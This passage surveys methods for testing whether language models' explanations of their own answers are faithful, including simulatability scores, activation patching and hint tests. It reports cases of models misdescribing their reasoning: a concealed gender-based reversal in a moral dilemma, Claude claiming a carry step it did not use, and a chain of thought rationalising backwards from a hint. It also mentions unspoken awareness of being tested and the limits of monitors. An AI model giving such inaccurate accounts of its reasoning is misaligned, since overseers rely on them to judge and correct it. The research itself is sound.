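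Finally, the comparison needs a rule for deciding which factors an explanation presents as important. Siegel and colleagues search the explanation for the inserted word or another form of it. This misses synonyms, and it counts "the colour is irrelevant here" as a mention of the colour. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, but those explanations came from small models trained on short, formulaic examples. A judge model can detect a paraphrase or a dismissal, but Siegel and colleagues tried one and concluded that it might introduce other errors.

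*Walk the Talk?* records how often explanations cite a concept, not how much weight they give it, so even a perfect judge would recover only part of what an explanation claims. If every explanation said "mainly her symptoms, and to a small extent her age", both concepts would count as cited 100% of the time.

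## Testing whether an observer can predict the model from its explanation

In a prediction test, an observer (a person or another language model) reads the explanation and predicts what the model will do. The prediction is either right or wrong, so the test doesn't need a list of factors or a rule for what counts as citing one. Researchers can change several parts of the input at once, so the test can also catch an explanation that names the right factors but misdescribes how they combine.

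### Explanations that give away the answer

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three tests of how well people can interpret a model. One, according to *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019), is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output for a given input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that this is trivial if the person also receives an explanation that reveals the output. LIME, for example, scores the parts of an input but also displays a probability for the model's answer, which a participant can read off.

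Researchers can hide the model's answer from the observer, as in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), where participants used an AI's explanations to predict its decisions in 20 test trials. This is harder when the explanation is in prose, because the reasoning usually makes the conclusion obvious.

An explanation can give away the model's answer without showing how the model chose it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. One of their questions asks whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to passing out, death or exhaustion. The explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", gives away the answer "exhaustion". Leakage makes almost any explanation look predictive, but it isn't a fault in itself. The researchers estimate that explanations written by people leaked the answer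 about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

Their remedy is the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score. A small language model acts as the observer and predicts each answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. An explanation scores 1 if the observer needed it to be right, −1 if the observer was right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average these scores separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then take the mean of the two averages:

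LAS = (average for leaking explanations + average for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 20 raise it only from 50% to 55%. The overall gain is 33 percentage points, but LAS is (0.40 + 0.05)/2, or 0.225. LAS weights the two groups equally, so the larger one doesn't dominate through its size, but the leaking explanations still contribute 0.20 of the 0.225. An observer who can infer the answer from the explanation alone will nearly always be right with the question as well, so the average gain for leaking explanations mainly reflects how often the observer was wrong without them. The marathon explanation gets the maximum score of 1.

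### Asking about other inputs

Leaking the original answer helps the observer much less if they have to predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to free-form prose explanations. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

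For each explanation in a set of general-knowledge questions, a language model wrote ten related yes-or-no questions. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it implied nothing. They calculated two measures from the rest:

- Precision is the share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer.
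- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, measured for example by how many words they share.

If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the six questions have an average similarity of 0.3, generality is 0.7. Scoring explanations on precision alone would favour narrow ones. "Muslims do not consume pork" applies to fewer kinds of questions than "Humans do not consume meat", so an observer using it risks fewer wrong predictions.

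GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Chain-of-thought explanations did not do substantially better than post-hoc ones. Precision also didn't correlate with plausibility. For example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are correct, but GPT-4 then said it is not hard to find pork belly there.

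To check the measure, Chen, Zhong and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can at least detect explanations written for an answer the model didn't choose.

An observer can make a wrong prediction even when the explanation is not at fault. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, an observer will expect it to answer yes when asked whether pigs can. But a model that wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores would answer no without contradicting its explanation. A more serious weakness is that precision has no baseline. If observers could have predicted 80% of the answers without the explanation, a precision of 80% would mean the explanation had not improved their predictions.

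### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues add the missing comparison:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester chooses a similar input as the counterfactual.
3. An observer model, given the original question and answer, predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual.
4. The observer makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The tester puts the counterfactual to the model and scores both predictions.

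The observer knows the original answer both times, so an explanation gains nothing by leaking it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) expresses the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, so the explanations close a third of the gap to perfect prediction. A negative score means that they made predictions worse. A rise from 0.94 to 0.96 also gives 0.33, but in a test of 100 predictions that is only two more correct ones, so scores become unreliable when observers already predict well without explanations.

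NSG also depends on what the observer would have guessed without the explanation. In the loan example, "because income is high" scores 0.50 if the observer would have guessed "approve" every time, but 0.33 if the observer would have guessed "refuse".

Mayne and colleagues took their inputs from six tables of real or realistic records, on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and from a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the tables, each counterfactual was another record that differed from the original in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible cases. When the researchers instead tried editing one concept at a time, as *Walk the Talk?* does, one result was a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

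### What the explanations of 18 models were worth

The researchers tested 18 models on 1,000 pairs of inputs from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over five observer models. Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, neither of which is a frontier model. The relationship with model size was mixed.

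| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% for predictions of diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so observers would have predicted its answers more accurately without its explanations.

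The last column of the table gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, roughly 5% to 15% depending on the model. The name is a little too strong, because an explanation qualifies if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it, even if they were equally wrong before. Some of these explanations may have failed to help the observers without misleading any of them.

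In one of the moral dilemmas, a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. An observer who believed its explanation, which didn't mention gender, would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but two models are less likely to reverse in the same way by chance.

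However, concealed bias does not seem to cause most of the failures. In the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same. In the breast cancer dataset, they were 1.83 times as common when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy.

### The ceiling set by inconsistent answers

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, no explanation can make it perfectly predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the resulting limit on NSG by asking two models the counterfactual questions many times and calculating the NSG of an imaginary observer who always predicts each model's most frequent answer.

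For Qwen 3 32B, the limit was 77.8% and the measured NSG was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, they were 91.0% and 34.9%. The explanations therefore provided about 46% of the achievable gain for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. Inconsistent answers account for less than half of the shortfall.

The measure also gives no credit for admitting uncertainty. In a dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen one option "arbitrarily". If that was true, the explanation was accurate, but an observer who read it could still only guess what the model would choose.

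### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without describing the model's own process. For example, any sensible text about why an older patient might have heart disease could help an observer predict the answer for a younger one. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer, and measured NSG again. They used the top three models in each family and excluded observers from the same family as whichever model wrote the explanation.

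| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations | Share of the gain that survives the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations did better in all five families, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. But the advantage is small. Observers without an explanation were wrong on a little under 30% of pairs, so an extra 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG means roughly one more correct prediction per hundred pairs.

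Most of the gain therefore does not depend on access to the model's own process. Part of it probably comes from reducing observers' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation that ties the answer to a few features will make an observer less likely to expect every small edit to change the answer, whichever model wrote the explanation.

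The explanations could still be accurate despite the swap result, because models that learned from similar text may use similar criteria, just as two cardiologists with the same training may weigh the same symptoms. One cardiologist's explanation could then fairly describe the other's reasoning, although it was never meant to. But the results would also fit explanations that merely repeat common beliefs about heart disease, provided the model's answers follow those beliefs. So a positive NSG is evidence that an explanation helps people predict the model's answers, but not that the model was reporting on itself.

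The small remaining advantage is better evidence for self-knowledge, but Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that it could have more than one cause. The models may be able to inspect their own processing, or they may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. Models that reason before answering can also draw on that reasoning when they write the explanation. The Gemma models don't reason before answering and still had an advantage, but it was the smallest of the five.

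One case illustrates model-specific information in an explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for an otherwise similar employee with more education and longer service. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

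### Stronger observers and human observers

Explanations help an observer less when it can already predict the model well. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as an observer from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, which was more accurate without explanations than Qwen3-32B was with them, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The size of the gain varied between observers, but the ranking of the explained models was fairly stable.

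Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions. They tested explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 using seven kinds of follow-up question. Three kinds were written freely by language models, and the other four by making a specified change to the original question, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key word for a related one, or adding background facts. With explanations, the accuracy of a weaker judge model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rose by about 31 percentage points on average, and that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15.

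These gains look larger than those of Mayne and colleagues partly because of how Hong and Roth scored them. The judges could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. In one condition, where GPT-4 wrote both the explanations and the follow-up questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 62.2% to 80.7%. But GPT-4.1 also guessed more often, on 91.0% of questions instead of 74.5%, and its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 83.5% to 88.6%. If a coin toss had settled the questions it declined, the gain would have been about 10 points instead of 18.5.

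How much explanations helped also depended on the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up added background facts, GPT-4.1 could predict most of GPT-4's answers without an explanation, and seeing one raised its accuracy by only one or two points.

The 28 human participants had to guess every time. They predicted GPT-4's answers first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing the questions a second time may have contributed to this rise, but the result is still a reason for caution about using explanations to decide how far to trust a model. Hong and Roth describe participants who abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that had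 no bearing on the model's next answer.

### When the behaviour is surprising

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no gain from ordinary self-explanations. They studied unexpected behaviour in replies to prompts taken mostly from real chatbot conversations. A language model flagged the behaviour, and an agent looked for its cause by editing the prompt and sampling 30 replies to each version. In 26 of 30 replies to one prompt, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could return. When the agent renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

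Observers read the conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred, both with and without the model's own explanation of that behaviour. Across five observers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, the explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B gave no improvement over the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on explanations from the investigations. The new explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate, because they contained confident predictions of specific effects that were often wrong.

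| Study | What the model explains | How the counterfactuals arise | What the observer has without the explanation | Gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Choices between two options, mostly about records in a table | Mostly other records differing in at most two features | The question and the model's answer | NSG of 11% to 37% |
| Hong and Roth | Yes-or-no answers to general-knowledge questions | Questions rewritten freely or by specified changes | The question and the model's answer | 15 to 31 points for judge models, 2 for people |
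| Karvonen and colleagues | Surprising behaviour in open-ended replies | Edits that an agent thought might reveal the cause | The whole conversation, including the reply | None |

The choice of model can't explain the difference between the first and last rows, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 29.2% on the tabular data and dilemmas. Karvonen and colleagues ran the model without reasoning, but Mayne and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning made little difference in the two models where they varied it.

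Observers in the later study started with more information, since a full reply may already contain the model's reasons. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task made the difference, and this is probably the larger factor. They selected behaviour that looked odd, so its causes were often ones that neither a reader nor the model would think of. For example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list, the model chose it in all 30 runs and gave the show's popularity as the reason in its CoT. When the show was at the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs, an effect of order that a reader of that CoT would not have expected.

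Mayne and colleagues' own results are also weaker outside the tabular data. On questions about social stereotypes, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, close to the low figure for the moral dilemmas.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for self-knowledge, but instead of using the swap, they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Both models received the same data about each target, and neither predicted itself better than the other model did. This result is compatible with the small advantage in the swap experiment because it concerns trained predictions, not explanations. The researchers also suggest that such an advantage might appear only with more training data. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a gain in prediction as evidence of introspection.

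The swap result and the null result would both follow if most explanations cite considerations that many models share. Such explanations would help an observer predict routine decisions, and another model's explanation would do nearly as well, but they would stop helping when the model does something those considerations don't predict. A tester could check this by limiting the swap to pairs like the one with the two employees, where both models gave the same answer to the original input but different answers to the counterfactual. If explanations describe the criteria of the model that wrote them, their advantage over swapped ones should be much larger on those pairs than the few points of NSG found so far.

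## Comparing the explanation with the model's internal computation

An explanation can predict all of a model's answers and still misdescribe how the model computes them, as in the example of the loan model with a stored table. To check the description, researchers need a way to compare a sentence with the arrays of numbers inside the model.

### What it means for a sentence to match a computation

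Barez and colleagues adopt causal abstraction as their standard. Under this standard, the tester treats the explanation as a small calculation and pairs each part of it with an internal state of the model. The explanation is faithful if changing a part of the calculation always has the same effect as changing the paired state.

Suppose a model's explanation for its answer to 36 + 59 is that it added the units, carried the 1 and added the tens. If this is correct, some internal state should represent the carried 1. To test this, the tester runs the model on 32 + 51, which needs no carry, copies that state and inserts it into the run on 36 + 59. Without the carry, the sum would be 85. If the model also answers 85, the explanation has passed one check. If it still answers 95, either the explanation is wrong or the tester picked the wrong state.

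An explanation rarely matches the model's internal computation exactly, so a tester can report the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted. Existing measures for prose explanations fall short of this standard to varying degrees.

### Whether the same words drive the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, propose a measure called CC-SHAP:

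1. Hide many combinations of input tokens and calculate how much each token raises or lowers the probability of the answer on average. This average is the token's Shapley value.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, which gives the token's share of the total contribution.
3. Do the same for each token of the explanation, and average the shares.
4. Compare the two lists of shares.

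If *a* is a token's share for the answer and *e* its share for the explanation, then

CC-SHAP = Σ*ae* / √(Σ*a*² × Σ*e*²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the shares are in the same proportions. A 20-token input has over a million possible combinations, so the researchers sample 41 of them.

Here are some invented shares for the loan applicant with a high income, debts and a favoured postcode:

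| | Income | Debts | Postcode | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Explanation, case 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Explanation, case 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The explanation could be "because income is high" in both cases. In case 2 the postcode helped to produce this sentence just as it helped to produce the answer, so the score is perfect even though the sentence doesn't mention the postcode. The calculation doesn't take into account what the explanation says, so even "the postcode made no difference" could score 1.00.

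Parcalabescu and Frank argue that faithfulness at least requires similar contributions. This is also doubtful, because if a model truthfully writes that the debts made no difference, the word "debts" in the input contributes to the explanation but not to the answer, and this difference lowers the score.

Across the 11 models tested, average scores on three of the tasks ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. The highest came from GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a task where it chose correctly between two sentences 49% of the time. Evidently, a model can rely on the same words when it answers and when it explains, even if it is guessing.

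CC-SHAP hides parts of the input and records the output probabilities, as other experiments on inputs do, so it doesn't examine the model's internal computation. Parcalabescu and Frank say it measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because a model might use quite different parameters to answer and to explain. They still think it comes closer to the model's workings than tests that only compare outputs.

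### Patching internal states

Activation patching does intervene inside the model. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use it in a measure called Causal Faithfulness, which needs three kinds of run:

- In the clean run, the model processes the original input.
- In the corrupted run, it processes a version in which a few replaced words change the answer.
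- In the patched run, it processes the corrupted input again, but the tester inserts one internal state from the clean run.

The effect of that state is the probability of the original answer in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the probability is 90% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 58% in the patched run, the effect is 48 percentage points, or 60% of the 80-point drop caused by the corruption.

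A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the tester repeats the patched run for every combination of token and layer. With 30 tokens and 40 layers, there are 1,200 runs. The result is a grid of effects on the answer. A second grid gives the effects on the explanation, averaged over the explanation's tokens. Causal Faithfulness is the cosine similarity of the two grids.

Yeo and colleagues tested six versions of Google's Gemma 2 on 100 examples per task. These are some of their results, with CC-SHAP for comparison:

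| Model | Causal Faithfulness, five-option questions | Causal Faithfulness, sentences that defy common sense | CC-SHAP, sentences that defy common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| 2B, chat | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 9B | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 9B, chat | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 27B | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 27B, chat | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The chat versions, which have had further training to follow instructions, score higher on Causal Faithfulness in every pair. The two measures disagree most about the smallest model. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to CC-SHAP, because hiding arbitrary words produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. In their comparison, patching gave the replaced words more weight than the rest of the sentence in nearly 95% of cases, whereas Shapley values did so for both versions of the sentence in only 50%. But this comparison favors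 patching, because the clean and corrupted inputs differ only in the replaced words, so only information from those words can restore the answer.

This also limits what patching can reveal. If a tester replaces only the loan applicant's income, the grids show how information about income travels through the model, but not how information about the postcode does.

Causal Faithfulness also shares CC-SHAP's main weakness. In one published example, a sentence describes two girls hanging tinsel on a tree in a room with blue curtains, and the model has to say whether one can infer that the curtains are red. It correctly answers no, but explains that the sentence gives information about the girls and the tree, "not about the curtains' color", even though the sentence does give the colour. This explanation scores 0.74, well above the average of any model in the study.

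A faithful explanation may not need to come from the same layers as the answer, because describing a calculation is a different task from doing it. Yeo and colleagues concede that nobody has rigorously defined how fine-grained a match faithfulness requires.

### Looking for the explanation's concepts inside the model

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, begin with what the explanation says. A language model lists the concepts that the explanation presents as important, and an interpretability method then checks each one against internal states in a chosen part of the model. The score is simple:

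*F* = stated concepts that pass the check / all stated concepts

They first applied this to two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model can answer by first identifying the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country, Sweden. A tool called Patchscopes inserts an internal state into a separate prompt, where the model describes it in words. The explanation counts as faithful if the person it names appears in at least one of these descriptions. One explanation failed because it named the linguist Morris Halle while the model's internal states pointed to Noam Chomsky.

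The last three columns below cover only the questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Correct answers | Explanation names the right link | Right link found inside | Link named in the explanation found inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

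Between about half and two thirds of the explanations for correct answers matched. Bhan and colleagues suggest that in many of the other cases the model took a shortcut, for example by associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. But Patchscopes may also have missed a link that was there. It can also report a link that wasn't there, because the model might add the director's name while describing a state that represents only the film. Even if a state does represent Bergman, the model might not use it to produce the answer.

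The version for classifying texts does test influence. To find a concept's direction, the researchers average the model's internal states for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it. They then remove increasing amounts of that direction from the states and fit a straight line to the answer's probability. As printed, the formula counts a concept only if the slope is positive, meaning the answer becomes more likely as the concept disappears. They presumably meant to require a negative slope, or to accept either sign.

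Scores for correctly classified texts ranged from 53% to 96%. Gemma 2 9B scored 96% on news articles but 56% on legal documents, so a score on one task is a poor guide to the score on another.

The formula counts only the concepts an explanation states, so it penalises false citations but not omissions. "Because income is high" would score 100% as long as income mattered, even if the postcode mattered too.

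### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers studied addition in much finer detail. They split Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity into features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, and traced how the features influence one another. To see what each feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

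The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel routes. One makes a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit and works like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit feature was also active in text with no visible sum. Claude used it to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore affects what Claude writes, and its label matches its effect.

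The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in a conversation and traced the answer again. The same kinds of features produced it. Claude then reported the school method, but only one of that method's three steps matches those features.

| What Claude reported | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15, which puts a 5 in the units | A last-digit feature that leads to "the sum ends in 5" |
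| It carried the 1 | No such step; the rough estimate places the answer in the nineties |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | No separate sum of the tens |

One could say that Claude answered a different question, which was how to justify 95. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" often wants a method that others can check, and Claude gave a valid one. The reply is correct as a justification, and a justification doesn't have to be faithful to the computation that produced the answer.

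But Claude used the past tense to describe what it had done, and someone might rely on that description to judge where it could go wrong. Forgetting a carry causes mistakes only when the units add up to 10 or more, whereas a poor estimate could also give a wrong answer for 32 + 51, where there is nothing to carry.

Barez and colleagues classify this case as "lossy, not false", since the reply leaves out the lookup and the estimate. That seems too lenient. An abstraction may leave out steps, but Claude's reply also adds a carry. As a description of the computation, the reply is right about the last digit and, as far as the researchers could see, wrong about the carry. Claude could have left out the same steps and still been accurate by saying "I worked out the last digit separately from the rough size".

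Anthropic's researchers attribute the mismatch to how Claude was trained. Claude learned to explain addition from text written by people, but it developed its own method of adding, and nothing required the explanation to match the method.

Models can learn to report on their internals more accurately. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to describe the results of activation patching, and each described its own results better than the other model did. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same two models to predict how edits would change their behaviour and found no such advantage. One possible reason for the difference is that the patching study also gave the models the internal state in question. A model may be better at reading states in its own format, which would not mean that it could report those states without being given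 them.

### How far to trust the internal evidence

Internal evidence is most convincing when an intervention confirms it. Barez and colleagues recount another case from Anthropic's research, in which researchers gave Claude a trigonometry problem it could not calculate and a hint that the answer was 4. In its CoT, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to reach 4. Tracing the features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features involved, Claude moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the hint, it altered its CoT to fit. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, it calculated 8 regardless of the hint.

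Claims that something is absent, such as "we found no carry", rest on weaker evidence than claims such as "changing this feature changed the year to 1998". The researchers' picture of the model is an approximation, and it doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. They also chose to publish cases where the method had worked.

The tools for reading a model's internal computation also keep changing. Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) informally report early results from a new version that discards noisy data, filters out spurious words, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model uses. An explanation that failed because the old version did not find a concept might pass with the new one, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

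Translations of internal states into sentences also need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They supported these findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Without that support, a translation would have suggested what to investigate but would not have been reliable enough to use as a standard for judging another explanation.

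Whether an explanation matches the computation also depends on the level of description. Carrying the 1 describes Claude's addition well at the level of inputs and outputs, but not at the level of features. At the level of individual neurons, even "a rough estimate and a last digit" is a simplification. The tester also chooses which internal state to pair with each part of the explanation, and with enough freedom could make almost any explanation fit. In a fair test, the tester fixes the level and the pairing in advance, then tries them on new inputs.

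The two best-known interpretability teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, a year before Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic. Lindsey also says that the need to inspect models' internals is growing. One reason is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

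Monitoring is easier than certifying an explanation. A monitor is useful if it sometimes detects reasoning that the model did not write down. Certifying an explanation requires showing that the model used the stated steps to reach the particular answer being explained.

Comparing an explanation with the model's internal computation requires access to the weights, and even CC-SHAP needs output probabilities, which many commercial providers do not supply. Yeo and colleagues and Bhan and colleagues used models whose weights anyone can download. Only Anthropic, or researchers with its permission, could have done the study of Claude's addition.

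## When an influence goes unmentioned: unfaithful or incomplete

An account of a computation can leave things out without saying anything false. Barez and colleagues excused Claude's account of its addition on these grounds. Every hint test raises the same question of whether a CoT that omits a hint that changed the answer is unfaithful or only incomplete.

Hint tests count a chain of thought (CoT) as unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the model's answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that this omission alone doesn't prove the CoT unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many components working in parallel, so any account of it in sentences has to compress it, and a compressed account can still be accurate about what it includes. They don't claim that all CoTs are faithful.

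One of their questions asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model writes that the path must be complete and answers "closed". When metadata in the prompt gives "open" as the answer, the model writes that the path must be unobstructed and answers "open", and its CoT never mentions the metadata.

### The same CoTs under three tests

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions, using three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata containing an answer, and black squares marking an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its CoT failed the hint test about 80% of the time or more in every combination. For two larger models, the rate was as low as 65%.

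They then put the failed CoTs through the filler test, which replaces the CoT with "...", and the unlearning test. Adding up their counts for the small models gives these totals:

| Model | Failed the hint test | Of those, passed the filler test | Of those, passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,570 of 4,910 (93%) | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 745 of 755 (99%) | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
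| Llama 3 8B | 2,503 of 2,538 (99%) | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |

The totals in the last two columns are smaller where a test didn't apply. Most of Llama 3 8B's CoTs were unusable for the filler test, largely because they were empty or contained only end markers. An empty CoT can't mention a hint, so this model's 99% is weak evidence about its reasoning.

A CoT passes the unlearning test only if the model gives the hinted answer even without a CoT, but it passes the filler test only if removing the CoT changes the answer. Largely different CoTs therefore pass the two tests. If no CoT passed both, 81% of Llama 3.2 3B's failed CoTs and 42% of Gemma's passed one of them.

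Some of Gemma's passes may be noise. With professor hints on easy science questions, unlearning a sentence also changed 7.5% of the model's answers to other questions. A CoT passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. If each unlearning has a 7.5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-sentence CoT would pass 32% of the time, close to the measured 34%. The same calculation for Llama 3.2 3B gives 11%, far below the measured 65%, so noise is unlikely to explain that result.

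These results are evidence against treating every CoT that fails a hint test as having no effect on the answer. They don't show that the hint test was wrong. The loan model's CoT also determined the answer, but it omitted the postcode, a factor that mattered.

### How much of the influence passes through the text

A hint can affect the answer directly, or it can change the CoT, which then changes the answer. Mediation analysis estimates the two routes separately. Zaman and Srivastava took a CoT that the model wrote without the hint (the old CoT) and one that it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it (the new CoT), and combined each with different prompts. If *P* is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions:

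Direct effect = *P*(hint, old CoT) − *P*(no hint, old CoT)

Indirect effect = *P*(no hint, new CoT) − *P*(no hint, old CoT)

Here are some invented probabilities of the answer "open" in the electrical example:

| | Old CoT | New CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the metadata | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the metadata | 0.30 | 0.90 |

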